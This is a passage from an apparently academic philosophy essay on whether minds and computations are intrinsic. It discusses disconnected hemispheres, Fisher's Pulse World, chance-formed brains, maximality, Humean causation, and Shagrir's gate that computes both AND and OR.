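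The results bear less directly on the surrogate body. The researchers, rather than the brain, set the pump's pressure, so cells can survive for six hours with much less two-way regulation than Thompson and Cosmelli describe. However, the brain had kept its own blood vessels, which can still adjust the flow locally, and it never showed the organised activity that would have made large and changing demands on the blood supply. Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023) report in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* that pig brains can keep functioning while a machine controls their circulation, which suggests that a mechanical pump is not in itself an obstacle.

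Other organs may still matter. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports experiments comparing isolated brains on a blood-based supply with brains that also had a liver in the circuit. The paper concludes that the liver helps preserve neurons and the cortex's electrical activity. We would expect this result if a good vat had to contain more and more of a body. But it doesn't show that the liver helps constitute anything the brain does, since something that only supports the brain's activity can make just as much difference.

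### Disconnected hemispheres in awake patients

Surgeons treat some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain. This operation, a hemispherotomy, leaves the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. Afterwards, the patient speaks and acts using the other hemisphere. The disconnected one gets no signals from the senses, except sometimes smell, and it can't move any part of the body.

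In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether such tissue could be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a conscious state that sensory input doesn't shape and motor output can't express. Besides disconnected hemispheres, they consider cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and brains kept alive outside the skull. None of these can report an experience, so any evidence has to come from their physical activity. According to GIGA-Consciousness' *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Bayne and colleagues propose measuring the entropy and complexity of that activity.

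In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and again between about seven months and three years after it. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large part of one. In all ten, slow waves of less than two cycles per second had become stronger over the disconnected cortex.

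The researchers also measured how the strength of activity changed with its frequency. Strength falls roughly in proportion to 1/*f*^*a*, where *f* is the frequency, and a larger *a* means that slow activity is more dominant. The value of *a* typically rises in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and it rose in the disconnected cortex of every child. Compared with recordings from 44 children without neurological abnormalities, the disconnected cortex resembled the deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while the other hemisphere was closest to being awake. However, the slow waves in the disconnected cortex were smaller and longer than in normal sleep, and it had no sleep spindles (bursts of faster activity), probably because these depend on the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain.

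The hemispheres had lost their connections with each other, but only the disconnected one had lost signals from the thalamus and brain stem. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that losing these signals was the main cause of the slow waves. They tentatively infer that the disconnected cortex has reduced awareness or none.

There are good reasons for the caution. In the cited studies, people woken from non-REM sleep reported dreams 12 to 45 per cent of the time, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite prominent slow waves. Scalp electrodes may also miss small areas of more wakeful activity. Finally, activity in the diseased cortex was already slightly slower than on the other side before surgery.

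The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people remember or daydream. They scanned 26 patients after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy people, but only eight of the disconnected hemispheres had little enough damage for this analysis. In those eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together, with no significant difference from the healthy group. With so few hemispheres, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. The usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker.

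Bauer and colleagues regard activity in this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that this activity can persist in coma, under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. The two studies are compatible, because a disconnected hemisphere could keep a large-scale pattern of connections and still be in a state like deep sleep.

If researchers found an island of awareness in a disconnected hemisphere, it would count against the view that conscious experience always requires present interaction with the world. It would not show that experience can occur without a living body, because a living body still supplies the hemisphere with oxygen, glucose and hormones. Colombo and colleagues note that the disconnected cortex, unlike an organoid, developed in a brain that was in contact with a body and its surroundings, so some arguments against consciousness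 in organoids do not apply to it.

For a functionalist, these hemispheres raise a problem even if none of them is conscious. The isolation procedure was supposed to keep a system's inputs and supplies, but the signals from the thalamus and brain stem don't clearly belong to either category. Some carry information from the senses, while others help keep the cortex awake, which changes how it would respond to almost any other signal. One could list these waking signals as inputs. The cortex's table would then have one set of rows for when they are present and another for when they are absent, and the operation would only have restricted the cortex to the second set. Or one could treat them as supplies, and the disconnected hemisphere would then be more like a gate without power.

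On the first description, the hemisphere has kept much of its functional organisation, apart from any damage done by the disease and surgery. On the second, it has stopped working. The physiological facts are the same on both descriptions. We can't choose between them by asking what the hemisphere would do by itself, because it has been by itself for years and we still have to decide whether the slow waves are part of its function or result from the loss of what it needs.

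## Identical brains in different surroundings

The operation physically changed the disconnected hemisphere. Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, instead imagines two brains that are, for a moment, exactly alike, and argues that their owners have very different minds. This challenges Pruss's assumption that having a mind is intrinsic, so that a perfect duplicate of someone with a mind would have one too.

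Philosophers already had reason to think that some facts about a mind depend on its surroundings. In 1973 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that a different substance, XYZ, takes the place of H₂O. People there who think about "water" are thinking about XYZ, even if their brains match ours. But Putnam was willing to assume that they would share our kinds of mental state. If someone here hopes that the water is cold, her counterpart also has a hope, but it is about XYZ.

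Fisher argues against mental internalism, the view that if two heads are exactly alike at a given time, their owners are mentally alike at that time. He thinks it is false of emotions, rationality, moral character and conscious experience, as well as of what thoughts are about.

### Pulse World

Pulse World orbits a pulsar, a fast-spinning star that sweeps radiation around like a lighthouse. A brief pulse hits the planet 100 times a second. The pulses would wreck a human visitor's thinking by pushing her brain from state to state in a senseless order. The Pulselings, who evolved there, have brains much like ours that control very different bodies, and the pulses help move each brain into the right next state. This help lets Pulselings build highways and study philosophy. On Earth, without the pulses, a Pulseling would be as deranged as a human on Pulse World.

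In Fisher's example, Paula, a Pulseling, is driving and has just seen the sign for her exit, sooner than she expected. She is giddy with excitement and enjoys the wind in her tentacles. Edna, a human, is playing the saxophone to an audience and is nervous that it will squeak. Each would describe herself this way, and her behaviour and past support the description. But at this moment, between two pulses, the contents of their heads are exactly alike. According to mental internalism, the two must therefore be mentally alike. They plainly are not, so Fisher concludes that internalism is false.

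Fisher considers whether one kind of brain could do both jobs, starting with heads full of silicon circuits. A circuit could contain the pathways of two control systems, one for each body. Radio receivers at the junctions would send current one way if regular pulses were arriving and the other way if they were not. He then makes three assumptions to extend the point to neurons.

1. Behaviour results from a large number of fairly simple interactions among many elements, such as neurons.
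2. For any set of these elements and any simple way in which they might interact, some possible pulse would make them interact in that way.
3. If one possible pulse would have one such effect and another would have a second, compatible effect, some possible pulse would have both.

He illustrates the second presumption with a neuron that works like an AND gate, becoming highly active only if both its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are strongly stimulated. Pulses could turn it into an OR gate by adding stimulation. For example, if the neuron fires at 2 units of stimulation and each active dendrite supplies 1, pulses that supply 1 more unit would let either dendrite alone make it fire.

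| Active dendrites | Total without pulses | Fires? | Total with pulses | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | 1 | No |
| One | 1 | No | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The third presumption is harder to accept when the pulse has to make one of two identical neurons work as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate. Fisher's solution is a pulse that sets off a smaller pulse at the front of each head it reaches. The smaller pulse changes its effect as it sweeps backwards, so it can affect identical neurons differently depending on how far back they are. This works whichever way a Pulseling is facing. Some possible pulse would combine enough of these effects to make a brain like Edna's suitable for driving Paula's car.

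Real radiation might not be able to do this without destroying the brain, but Fisher's example only has to be logically possible, like Putnam's XYZ and Pruss's watcher.

Pulse World is compatible with Pruss's premise, because Edna and Paula both have minds. The premise is false only if some duplicate of a person with a mind has no mind. But Fisher's presumptions seem to allow for that as well. Suppose pulses have made a brain's neurons fire pointlessly for its whole existence, so that it has never controlled anything or responded sensibly to anything. Between two pulses, it happens to match Edna's brain exactly. If pulses can give Paula a different mind from Edna's, they can presumably leave this brain without a mind. So a defender of the premise has to find a flaw in Fisher's reasoning.

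### Pulses and oxygen

An internalist might say that Paula isn't thinking, however cleverly her body behaves, because pulses of radiation keep pushing her brain from one state to another. Fisher objects that we then couldn't explain most of what Pulselings do. We couldn't distinguish a contented Pulseling from one in agony, or one who chose sensibly from one who chose badly, although these distinctions would help us predict their behaviour as much as they help us predict ours.

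His other objection is that human brains depend on outside factors too. They need oxygen-rich blood free of hallucinogens, gravity and radiation that aren't too strong, and sensory stimuli that don't cause seizures. Without oxygen, a human's neurons would behave very differently, as Paula's would without pulses. Anyone who thinks the pulses disqualify Paula has to explain why oxygen doesn't disqualify us. Fisher adds that, for all we know, our own sun emits undiscovered pulses on which human thought depends. If physicists detected them, we would conclude that thinking needs one more outside condition than we had realised, not that nobody had ever had a rational thought.

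An internalist could answer that oxygen and pulses do different jobs. Oxygen allows neurons to work but doesn't select which of them work as AND gates, whereas Fisher's pulses have to be right for each synapse in turn. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, so it doesn't show that part of what controls Paula's body is in the pulses. Hallucinogens in the blood also change how neurons affect one another, and so do the signals from the brain stem that keep the cortex awake. The pulses are also regular, so they carry no information about the road.

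If we treated the pulses as inputs, the two brains would have the same table, with some rows for pulses and some for none, and nobody would have to decide which surroundings were normal for either of them. But Edna and Paula would also share a functional organisation and be in the same state, so a functionalist would have to say that they were mentally alike. To distinguish them, the functionalist would have to say that the rows with pulses matter for Paula and the rows without them matter for Edna, and nothing in the table supports that.

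### Ten milliseconds between pulses

At 100 pulses a second, the gap between pulses is at most ten milliseconds, long enough for a neuron to respond once or twice. Surprise and enjoyment take much longer, so an internalist can say that no such state fits into the gap. If Paula's excitement lasts two seconds, about 200 pulses hit her, and each changes what is happening in her head. Edna's head does not match Paula's over any period long enough for either to feel anything. Friend (2021), in *Why I'm not a Humean*, reports John Hawthorne's related suggestion, from *Why Humeans are out of their minds* (2004), that a being that existed only for an instant would not last long enough to be conscious.

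Fisher says he chose pulses partly because the two heads then stay alike for a period and not just an instant. If that period is short, the heads are alike too briefly to matter. He could lengthen it by slowing the pulses down, but this would weaken his case that the minds are different. Between pulses, nothing makes the activity in Paula's brain diverge from the activity in Edna's. If the gap lasted ten seconds and the heads stayed alike throughout, Paula's brain would go through ten seconds of the activity that accompanies stage fright in Edna, and it would send Paula's tentacles the commands that move Edna's fingers. It would no longer be obvious that Paula was enjoying her drive.

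The internalist who gives this reply has changed her view slightly. She now holds that if exactly the same activity goes on in two people's heads for long enough, they have the same experiences during that period. This is a natural view of experience, and it is close to Maudlin's principle that the same physical activity brings the same experiences.

It is less convincing for beliefs. Paula studied mathematics, and she still believes what she learned while she is driving and not thinking about it. A belief like this doesn't need two seconds to happen, and Paula seems to have it during every gap. The internalist could say that having the belief at a moment consists in how the brain is disposed to behave over a longer period, but how Paula's brain will behave over that period depends on whether more pulses are coming.

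Functionalists have this problem with experience as well. They can agree that the heads differ over two seconds. But a functional role also includes what would have happened with other inputs, and for Paula's brain that depends on the pulses. The reply about duration therefore supports the claim that experience is intrinsic, but not the claim that functional organisation is. Since Pruss argues that experience and functional organisation are distinct, the reply is more useful to him than to a functionalist.

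### Present surroundings or history

If the present contents of the head don't determine someone's mental states, something else must help determine them. Fisher considers two theories of what. *Wide functionalism*, in his version, includes enough of the head's present surroundings to determine what is likely to happen in it next. He cites Gilbert Harman, Patricia Kitcher and Robert Wilson for positions of this kind. *Teleofunctionalism* includes enough of the individual's history to determine which processes are normal or appropriate for it. Here he cites Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander, Fred Dretske, David Papineau and Carolyn Price. Either theory can distinguish Edna from Paula, because only Paula lives among pulses and only her brain developed among them.

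Both theories have odd consequences. A wide functionalist has to say that Paula's mental state now depends partly on the next pulse, which has not reached her yet. A teleofunctionalist may have to say that her mental state depends on what happened to her ancestors.

This makes it hard for a wide functionalist to deal with idle interveners. If she counts only the outside things that are acting on the brain, she excludes the watcher and the bomb, but also the approaching pulse, which isn't acting on Paula's brain yet. If she counts whatever would affect what happens next, she has to include the watcher and the bomb along with the pulse. She could include the pulse because it will arrive and exclude the watcher because he will never act, but then whether Paula is enjoying herself now would depend on the future.

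Fisher prefers teleofunctionalism because of a principle he calls *mental inertia*, which holds that a change outside a creature's head makes no significant difference to the course of its mental states unless it also affects something inside the head. If a surgeon moved someone's brain to a vat extremely quickly, her thoughts would continue roughly as they would have anyway until the first unusual signals affected it. Fisher allows a few exceptions. For example, a woman who knows that her car is outside stops knowing this when a thief drives the car away, even if she doesn't hear the engine.

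Suppose that between two pulses somebody moves both brains into identical vats in identical surroundings. By mental inertia, Edna's brain still has the thoughts of a nervous saxophonist and Paula's still has those of an excited driver. Because the brains and their surroundings are alike, a wide functionalist cannot explain this difference. The brains differ in that one came from a human body and the other from a Pulseling's, and Fisher concludes that history matters and present surroundings do not.

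Fisher says that we have a strong intuitive commitment to the principle, and that wide functionalists should therefore give us a reason to abandon it, but he doesn't try to prove it. His conclusion about history also goes further than the vat example requires. The two brains were in different states a fraction of a second earlier, so an internalist could explain the difference between them by what had recently happened inside each head, without mentioning ancestors or bodies. Fisher says that similar cases would force us to look further outside the brain or further into the past, but he doesn't say how far.

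Mental inertia also supports another version of Pruss's argument. If a watcher sits down beside a woman at noon, nothing in her head changes, so by mental inertia she still has a mind a minute later, but the simple counterfactual test implies that she has lost it. Because this version doesn't mention duplicates, a functionalist can't answer it by citing Twin Earth or by saying that minds depend on history. Fisher denies that mental states are intrinsic, but his principle still implies that the watcher makes no difference.

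### A brain that forms by chance

Teleofunctionalists have more trouble with a creature that has no history. A brain that forms by chance in empty space, like the one Block discussed, is called a Boltzmann brain. Shiller imagines one that matches, atom for atom, the brain of someone enjoying a slice of apple pie.

He uses the chance brain to assess two restrictions that a functionalist might adopt to keep bizarre systems from counting as conscious. The first requires some of a system's parts to carry meaning, and the second requires its parts to have purposes. On the usual accounts, a brain state's meaning depends on what it tracks in the world or on how it helped the creature's ancestors survive, and a part's purpose depends on evolution or design. The chance brain's parts would have neither, so it would not be conscious under either restriction, even though the brain it matches is.

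Shiller thinks that some things do depend on context in this way. If the text of Shakespeare's complete works formed by chance in space, it would not be the complete works, because its marks would belong to no language. A laptop that formed in the same way might not count as a computer running Windows. But he finds the same dependence much less plausible for consciousness. He acknowledges that phenomenal externalists accept it, since they hold that what an experience is like depends partly on things outside the body. He asks what they should say about computer chips, which have no evolutionary history, and whether a clever engineer could make a system that was materially identical to a conscious one but was not conscious.

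A brain in empty space wouldn't last long enough to feel anything, so a fairer case would be a whole room that forms by chance and lasts for an hour, with air in it and a woman at a table eating pie. She remarks on the pastry and cries out when she bites her tongue. Perhaps her words don't refer to anything outside the room, but it is much harder to believe that her tongue doesn't hurt. A teleofunctionalist can reply that we shouldn't trust our reactions to such an outlandish case, but Fisher's argument depends on our reactions to Pulse World, which is also outlandish.

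There is also a moral reason to think that having a mind is intrinsic. If idle surroundings could remove a mind, a man could end a woman's mind by sitting down near her with a certain plan, and bring it back by dropping the plan. He could even do this from the other side of the world, as long as he had a camera on her and a fast enough device in her room. If moral status depends on having a mind, he would have taken away her moral status and returned it without affecting her in any way, which hardly anyone would accept.

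The chance woman is a slightly different case, because nobody has taken anything from her. But if minds need the right history, a visitor who found her bleeding would have no reason to help her for her own sake. Most of us would help without first asking where she came from. This judgement seems less secure than the one about the man with the plan, because it concerns a creature unlike any we have met. The man's case needs only an ordinary woman and a change that never reaches her.

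### One atom in a finger

Trenton Merricks and Theodore Sider disagree about whether consciousness is intrinsic. Their disagreement concerns a case in which a woman loses one atom from her left index finger and all her other atoms stay as they were. Those remaining atoms now compose a conscious being. They were in the same arrangement before the loss, so if consciousness is intrinsic, and if atoms and their arrangement determine a thing's intrinsic properties, they already composed a conscious being then. That being was not the woman, because she had one more atom. The same reasoning applies to every other atom she could have lost, so there would have been a vast number of conscious beings where she was.

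Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, finds this unbelievable. He says some of those beings would not survive a haircut, so considering one would be like considering murder. He concludes that consciousness is intrinsic, but that a thing's atoms and their arrangement do not determine whether it is conscious.

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, keeps the link between consciousness and the atoms but denies that consciousness is intrinsic. He observes that many ordinary kinds are *maximal*, which means roughly that a large part of a thing of that kind is not a thing of that kind, because it is part of a larger one. All of a house except one window is not a house, although it would have been one if the window had never existed. Sider thinks "conscious" works the same way. The woman minus one atom has a working brain and everything else needed for consciousness,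 but because it is part of her, we don't count it as conscious.

In one of his arguments, he describes a possible world containing only an exact duplicate of this large part. The duplicate would surely be conscious, since it has a working brain and is not part of anything bigger. If consciousness were intrinsic, the original part would have to be conscious too, and there would again be more than one conscious being in the chair.

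Katherine Hawley (1998) had already raised a similar doubt. She suggested that on Merricks's own account the atoms form a conscious being because they are suitably isolated, which would make being conscious depend on relations to other things. Merricks (1998), in *On Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic*, replied that a change in a thing's relations can cause an intrinsic change, as when a flame changes the shape of a nearby snowball. But the flame melts the snow, whereas in his own example the remaining atoms stay exactly as they were. The loss would therefore have to bring about something over and above the atoms, which Merricks is willing to accept and Sider is not.

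Sider also introduces a property, which he called pseudo-consciousness in an earlier draft, that is just like consciousness except that it is not maximal. It is intrinsic, and the woman shares it with all her large parts. He thinks it is unobjectionable for one chair to hold so many pseudo-conscious things, because they overlap almost completely and share a brain. Merricks replies that Sider has only renamed the many conscious things. He adds that if being conscious feels the same as being pseudo-conscious, nobody can tell by introspection which she is.

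Pruss (2019), in *Functionalism and maximalism*, argues that, in any case, functionalists cannot accept maximality. He adapts John Searle's Chinese room, in which a clerk who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules for manipulating symbols. In Pruss's version, the clerk needs one stylus and one wax tablet to do this. A functionalist who thinks that the whole arrangement has a mind must say that the clerk, stylus and tablet together are conscious. But the clerk, who is a very large part of that system, is also conscious, which maximality rules out.

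Whoever is right about maximality, the principle doesn't help functionalists with the watcher, because he is not attached to the woman and his arrival doesn't make her part of a larger conscious thing. If Sider is right, being conscious is not, strictly speaking, intrinsic. But Pruss could restate his argument in terms of pseudo-consciousness, which is intrinsic by definition, and it would work just as well.

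### Causation and distant events

Hawthorne's argument about consciousness has the same form as Pruss's but concerns causation. Hawthorne directs it against Humeanism, the view that every truth about a world like ours depends on how local qualities are distributed in space and time. On the simplest Humean account, one event causes another only if events of the first kind are always followed by events of the second. Whether a bonfire in someone's garden causes smoke then depends partly on what happens at other bonfires.

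Friend quotes the two premises of Hawthorne's argument against Humeanism. The first is that any exact duplicate of a region that wholly contains Hawthorne also contains someone with Hawthorne's conscious life. The second is that this conscious life has causal requirements. But for a Humean, whether one thing causes another depends on what happens elsewhere, so in some worlds a duplicate of Hawthorne would not meet those requirements and would not have his conscious life. That contradicts the first premise, and Hawthorne concludes that Humeanism is false.

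Weatherson replies in *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds* (2007) that the argument is invalid, because a thing can have an extrinsic property intrinsically. Whether a house contains an uncle usually depends on whether someone elsewhere has had a child. But any duplicate of the whole Earth, from its formation to its destruction, contains uncles, because it also contains their nieces and nephews. In the same way, Weatherson says, a human body might have its causal properties intrinsically. It contains billions of billions of particles that interact in systematic ways, and a Humean can say that these regularities are laws within the body even if the rest of the world is quite different.

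Daniel Pallies disputes this in *Why Humean Causation is Extrinsic* (2019). He imagines billions of planets arranged in a circle, one of them a duplicate of Earth. At the centre, an Author writes stories, and whatever she describes happens on one of the planets a second later. That single regularity is far simpler than a list of separate laws for each planet, so a Humean should count it as the law. If a bonfire on the duplicate Earth had been missing, its smoke would still have appeared, because the Author would still have written about the smoke. So the fire doesn't cause the smoke, and the states of people's brains on that planet presumably don't cause one another either.

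The Author is like Koons and Pruss's scripted manipulator, except that she is never idle. A functionalist could reasonably say that the Author's characters have no minds of their own. It would be harder to say this about a woman whose manipulator never acts, because the woman's brain states do cause one another.

One could use Weatherson's distinction to reply to Pruss that even if functional organisation is extrinsic in general, human brains may have theirs intrinsically, just as the Earth intrinsically contains uncles. This reply fails if functional organisation consists of simple counterfactuals, because the watcher can make those differ between exact duplicates. It could succeed only if functional roles consisted of something the watcher doesn't change, such as dispositions or causal powers.

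Weatherson also doubts Hawthorne's first premise. He imagines Tweedledee, who faces a perfectly symmetrical landscape and has an overwhelming feeling of symmetry. Tweedledum contains an exact duplicate of Tweedledee, but also has magnetic sensors in his skin and some extra brain cells to go with them. He faces a duplicate of the landscape, but a magnetic disturbance on his left gives him a jarring sensation, so he lacks the feeling of symmetry. This suggests that some feelings depend on there being nothing more in the head. But the example shows only that adding to someone's brain can change what she feels, and the watcher adds nothing to anyone's brain.

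Friend gives further reasons to be cautious about the premise. Dretske thinks the character of an experience depends on evolutionary history. Lewis thinks it depends on the role that a state of that kind plays in an "appropriate population". Some philosophers of perception hold that seeing a real object is a different experience from a matching hallucination, because the object is part of the first experience. Friend therefore proposes a weaker premise, that a duplicate would have *some* conscious life, though perhaps a different one, and says that none of these views conflicts with it. But the views that appeal to history do seem to conflict with it. If consciousness requires a history, as it does under the restrictions that Shiller discusses, the woman who formed by chance has no conscious life at all.

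The weaker premise is enough for Pruss, whose argument requires the watched woman to have a mind but not any particular experience. For Humeans who would reject that premise, Friend offers a still weaker one, that at least one region contains a conscious person and is such that all its duplicates would too. This region may be much larger than the person's body. Friend argues that denying even this would make the person's being conscious depend on the whole world, including the fact that nothing exists beyond it.

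The weakest version would not be enough for Pruss. The region might have to include the chair next to the woman, and a functionalist could then say that a duplicate of her beside an empty chair has a mind, while a duplicate beside a chair with a watcher in it does not. The functionalist would have to give up mental inertia, because the woman would stop having a mind when the watcher sat down and have one again when he left.

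## One device that computes two functions

Fisher's pulses turned an AND gate into an OR gate by changing how a neuron responded to its inputs. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes an electronic gate that fits both descriptions at once, without any change in its responses. The difficulty with the watched gate was to say which counterfactuals were true of it, but we can agree on all the counterfactuals about Shagrir's gate and still disagree about what it computes.

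### The three-level gate

The gate has two input lines and one output line. Each carries a low voltage (0 to 3 volts), a middle one (4 to 6) or a high one (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To describe the gate with 0s and 1s, we have to count the middle range as either 0 or 1.

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
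|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

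The third column is the table of an AND gate with some rows repeated, and the fourth is the table of an OR gate. Every row shows what the gate would do, and each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, as engineers ordinarily do. Neither table depends on pairing up states after the event, as somebody did with Block's bucket. Shagrir's claim is also much weaker than the claim that almost any object runs any program.

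Swapping the labels 0 and 1 gives a less interesting kind of ambiguity. Suppose a two-level gate outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Many philosophers regard this as a change of notation, because the gate distinguishes the same two voltages either way. In Shagrir's case, low always stands for 0 and high for 1, but the two descriptions group the voltages differently.

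The ambiguity carries over to larger devices. Shagrir describes another gate whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, this is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If middle counts as 1 too, it is an OR gate. When both of Shagrir's gates receive the same two inputs and only high counts as 1, the pair adds binary digits. Given 1 and 1, the AND gate outputs 1 and the XOR gate outputs 0, which together make "10", or two in binary. If middle also counts as 1, both are OR gates, so they output "11" and the pair does not add. Shagrir says that for any program we could build out of gates, we could build a device that implements both that program and a different one with the same number of gates.

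A third gate outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate on both groupings. But when both inputs are middle, the inputs and output are all 0 on one grouping and all 1 on the other. So even if we know which program a device is running, we may not know what state the program is in.

### Looking outside the device

Suppose I use the pair of gates to add, and you add with a different device that has no second description. We would say our devices perform the same computation. If I then use mine for something that depends on the two OR gates, we would no longer say so, although nothing inside it has changed. Shagrir infers that something besides the device's physical properties determines which of its programs counts as its computation. This is *computational externalism*, the view that what a system computes depends partly on things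 outside it.

Shagrir thinks that what the states represent determines which function the gate computes. If low and middle voltages both represent zero and high ones represent one, the gate computes AND. If middle voltages come to represent one, it computes OR. The computation would stay the same if low and middle voltages both came to represent apples and high ones came to represent oranges, because the grouping would not change.

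*The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (Harbecke and Shagrir, 2019) gives an example with a person in place of the gate. An aircraft marshaller raises one arm if he hears a beep in one earphone and both arms if he hears beeps in both. At a commercial airport, pilots move their aircraft only if both his arms are up, so Harbecke and Shagrir say he computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots take off if they see even one raised arm, and there he computes OR. He responds to the beeps with the same movements in both places.

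They add that we can explain his computation without describing how he interacts with the pilots. He would still compute the same function if he sat in a control tower and operated a robot on the runway while colleagues whispered "beep" in his ears. Their scientific example is David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges. The theory relies on sudden changes in light often occurring at the boundaries of objects, but it need not describe how the light reaches the eye.

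The marshaller example is not decisive, because it is also natural to say that he does the same thing in both places and the pilots use his signals differently. He and an airline pilot together implement AND, while he and a helicopter pilot together implement OR. On this description, the larger system changes, and we do not need to say that his own computation does.

Gualtiero Piccinini is also an externalist, but he thinks the relevant context extends no further than an animal's sense receptors and muscle fibres, or a computer's devices such as the keyboard and screen. Suppose the three-level gate controls a robot arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and middle outputs then have the same effect, so we have a reason to group them and call the gate an AND gate.

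But suppose a middle output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. We then have to decide whether a slight movement counts as movement, which is the original problem again. Piccinini says engineers usually build a device to perform its "maximal task", the one that uses all the inputs and outputs it can distinguish. By that rule, the gate computes a three-valued function. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) reply that devices often do less than they could. The arithmetic unit in a computer's processor, for example, typically has more inputs than any one of its jobs requires.

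Piccinini also holds that a computing mechanism has the function of computing, which is to process digits or similar items by a rule that depends on the differences between them and not on what they are made of. This distinguishes a computer from a stomach, whose function is to process particular chemicals. But AND and OR both depend only on such differences, so we can't tell from the general function of computing which one the gate follows.

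### Mice, hamsters and plankton

Fresco's *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (2021) extends the relevant context into the animal's environment. On a "long-arm" account, the inputs or outputs of a computation can lie outside the system, so an input might be a seed and not just the light that reaches the retina. Fresco imagines that a hopping mouse and a golden hamster have roughly the same small brain system. The system receives a hormone that signals hunger and a visual signal that food is near, and it can send a command to look for food. The mouse benefits from foraging only when it is hungry *and* sees food, so its system computes AND. The hamster, which stores food in its cheeks, benefits from foraging when it is hungry *or* sees food, so its system computes OR.

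The example does not explain why a hamster that is hungry but sees no food goes foraging while a mouse in that condition does not. If the two systems respond in exactly the same way, the cause must lie elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is a lower threshold in another part of the hamster's brain. Piccinini could then cite this nearby difference without mentioning seeds. The long-arm account has an advantage only where the facts inside the two animals do not determine which function each system computes.

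Fresco, Artiga and Wolf offer a better example, an imaginary plankton with two light receptors. It drifts when neither receptor gets light, swims upwards when both get bright light, and swims sideways for any other combination. It is a three-level gate whose output is movement. If its ancestors benefited because swimming upwards took them to food near the surface, the relevant output is whether it swims upwards, and it computes AND. If they benefited because swimming in any direction took them away from competitors, the relevant output is whether it swims at all, and it computes OR.

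On this teleofunctional account, we start with a part's most proximal function, the nearest effect it is supposed to have. For example, contracting is a more proximal function of the heart than pumping blood, which is more proximal than supplying the body with oxygen. We look at more distant functions, including effects outside the body, only if the nearer ones don't determine which computation the system performs. Fresco and colleagues therefore reject the view that a part's proper function is always its most proximal one. They also allow a system to have several functions, so if one part of the plankton's body uses the AND pattern and another uses the OR pattern, the system computes both.

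Their account implies that physically identical systems can differ in what they compute. Suppose some of the plankton drift to another continent, where the part that used to respond to the AND pattern starts to ignore it. Fresco and colleagues accept that the visual system no longer computes, although it works exactly as before. In another of their cases, a part that uses the OR pattern appears in a plankton by chance. They accept that this plankton's visual system still computes only AND, whereas the visual system of a physical duplicate whose corresponding part evolved also computes OR. But if the computation is supposed to be a mind, their account has the same problem with the plankton as teleofunctionalists had with the woman who formed by chance.

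### One three-valued structure

*Computational individualism* is the view that, under the same laws of nature, physically identical systems have the same computational structure whatever their surroundings. Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends this view with a test. Two voltages count as different digits for a system if it responds to them differently. By this test, Shagrir's gate has three digits and one three-valued table, wherever and however we use it.

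Piccinini holds that if a device as a whole uses only two digits, its computing parts do too. Tucker disagrees, and sees no reason why a part can't make distinctions that the whole doesn't. Suppose Shagrir's gate feeds a component that outputs a low voltage if it receives a low or middle one, and a high voltage if it receives a high one. The whole device is an AND gate with two digits, but the gate inside it still distinguishes three levels.

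Tucker also argues that externalists have trouble explaining *miscomputation*, which happens when a system computes something other than what it should. Suppose three devices of the same kind are all meant to output 5 volts or less for a certain input. One does so, a damaged one outputs 9 volts, and the third is too badly broken to output anything. If a device's purpose determined what it computes, all three would be computing the same function, which is absurd. He concludes that a device's purpose determines what it *should* compute, while its physical structure determines what it does compute.

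Piccinini answers in a comment on the paper that we use a device's purpose only to group its voltages into digits, and then look at what the device does with those digits. The damaged device has the same digits as the working one but turns them into different outputs, so it computes a different function. This is a good answer. Miscomputation gives us a reason to distinguish what a device does from what it should do, but an externalist can make that distinction too.

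Other philosophers take different views of which internal structure matters. Joe Dewhurst identifies a gate's computation with its physical table, including the voltages, so a gate that worked with water pressure could not perform the same computation. Dimitri Coelho Mollo identifies the computation with the table's pattern alone. For Shagrir's gate, that pattern is a table with three letters in place of the three voltage ranges, so a water gate could perform the same computation.

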